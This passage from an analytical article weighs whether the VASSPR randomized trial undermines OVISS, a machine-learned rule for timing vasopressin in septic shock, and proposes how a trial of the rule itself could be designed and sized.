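| Who or what decided the treatment group | Doctors | Random starting strategy, then monthly switches |
| Patients | 10,217 already on norepinephrine | 3,959 given any vasopressor for septic shock |
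| Share given vasopressin | 87% under the rule, 31% in practice | 68.0% and 42.7% of those likely to be treated differently |
| Deaths counted | In hospital | Within 28 days, anywhere |
| Result | Odds ratio 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) | 31.8% and 33.0% |

The trial's result, converted to an odds ratio of about 0.95, should not be compared with 0.81 because the two ratios measure different things. The populations may differ too. Murray and colleagues doubt that septic shock can be identified reliably in two of the OVISS databases, and even if it can, other differences between the populations could change the drug's effect.

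The trial's thresholds don't match the rule either. A quarter of the rule's recommended starts came at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 or less, below the trial's lower threshold. Another quarter came at 0.45 or more, above the higher threshold, so these patients would have started vasopressin later under the rule than under either strategy in the trial.

The modest difference in treatment also limits what the trial can rule out. Peltan and colleagues expected about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold. If these are the patients behind the 68.0% and 42.7%, the lower threshold led to vasopressin for an extra 18% of all patients. In an earlier trial, VASST, patients with less severe shock had a 28-day mortality of 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it, according to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*. Even if every extra patient in VASSPR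 had gained this full 9.2 points, overall mortality would have fallen by only about 1.6 points. A trial of this size would usually miss that. (Earlier treatment of the other patients could add to the effect.)

The VASST result only weakly supports early vasopressin. The trial found no overall benefit, and the test of whether vasopressin's effect differed between less and more severe shock gave P = 0.10.

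### What the rule's defenders can say

Romain Pirracchio, senior author of OVISS, argues in HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* that no single rule suits every patient. On this view, a fixed threshold is the wrong thing to test because it can help some patients and harm others. Suppose starting vasopressin at a threshold of 0.1 instead of 0.4 prevents four deaths per hundred in half the patients and causes four per hundred in the other half. A trial like VASSPR would find no difference, but a rule that started early only in the first half would prevent two deaths per hundred overall compared with always waiting until 0.4.

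This reply is sound but incomplete. OVISS offers some support for it, since matching any of three simpler rules was associated with higher odds of death. But those rules were weak comparisons. Two of them delayed vasopressin until the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min or blood pressure had been low for 12 hours, whereas Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 µg/kg/min or six hours. Nobody has shown that the learned rule does better than a sensible fixed threshold. It gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so it is not very selective, and most of its individual advice is about when to start.

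Defenders of the rule can also cite its association with less kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis. In OVISS, patients whose treatment matched the rule had far lower odds of needing it (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). In VASSPR, the median number of days without such treatment was 29 under both strategies. The equal medians are compatible with the OVISS result, because a median hardly changes when most patients never need the treatment. But strong confounding in the patient records could also produce an effect that large with an interval that narrow.

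### A trial of the rule itself

A direct test would run the OVISS model on live patient data and randomise whether doctors see its advice. The informative patients are those for whom the rule and usual care disagree. When the model first recommends vasopressin and the doctor hasn't started it, the software could randomly show or withhold the recommendation. To test the rule's advice to wait, the trial would also need patients whose doctors were about to start the drug before the rule recommended it.

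The trial should include a third group, in which the software recommends vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.25 µg/kg/min. Without this group, a benefit might come from giving more vasopressin or from reminding doctors to look at the patient, and a one-line protocol would work as well. The trial should count deaths by assigned group, whether or not doctors followed the advice. Comparing only the patients whose doctors complied would again confuse the effect of the advice with the effect of more attentive care.

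The hospital software for this largely exists. VASSPR built its thresholds into electronic drug orders and used pop-up reminders. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a planned 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that uses the electronic record to randomise patients to early or standard vasopressin. It mainly aims to show that the software can produce a real difference between the groups in the norepinephrine dose at which patients start vasopressin. This is a sensible first step, although the pilot tests dose thresholds, not the learned rule.

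The trial's size is the harder problem. A trial with two equal groups needs about 17,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 31%. That is more than four times as many as VASSPR enrolled, and the third group would add thousands more.
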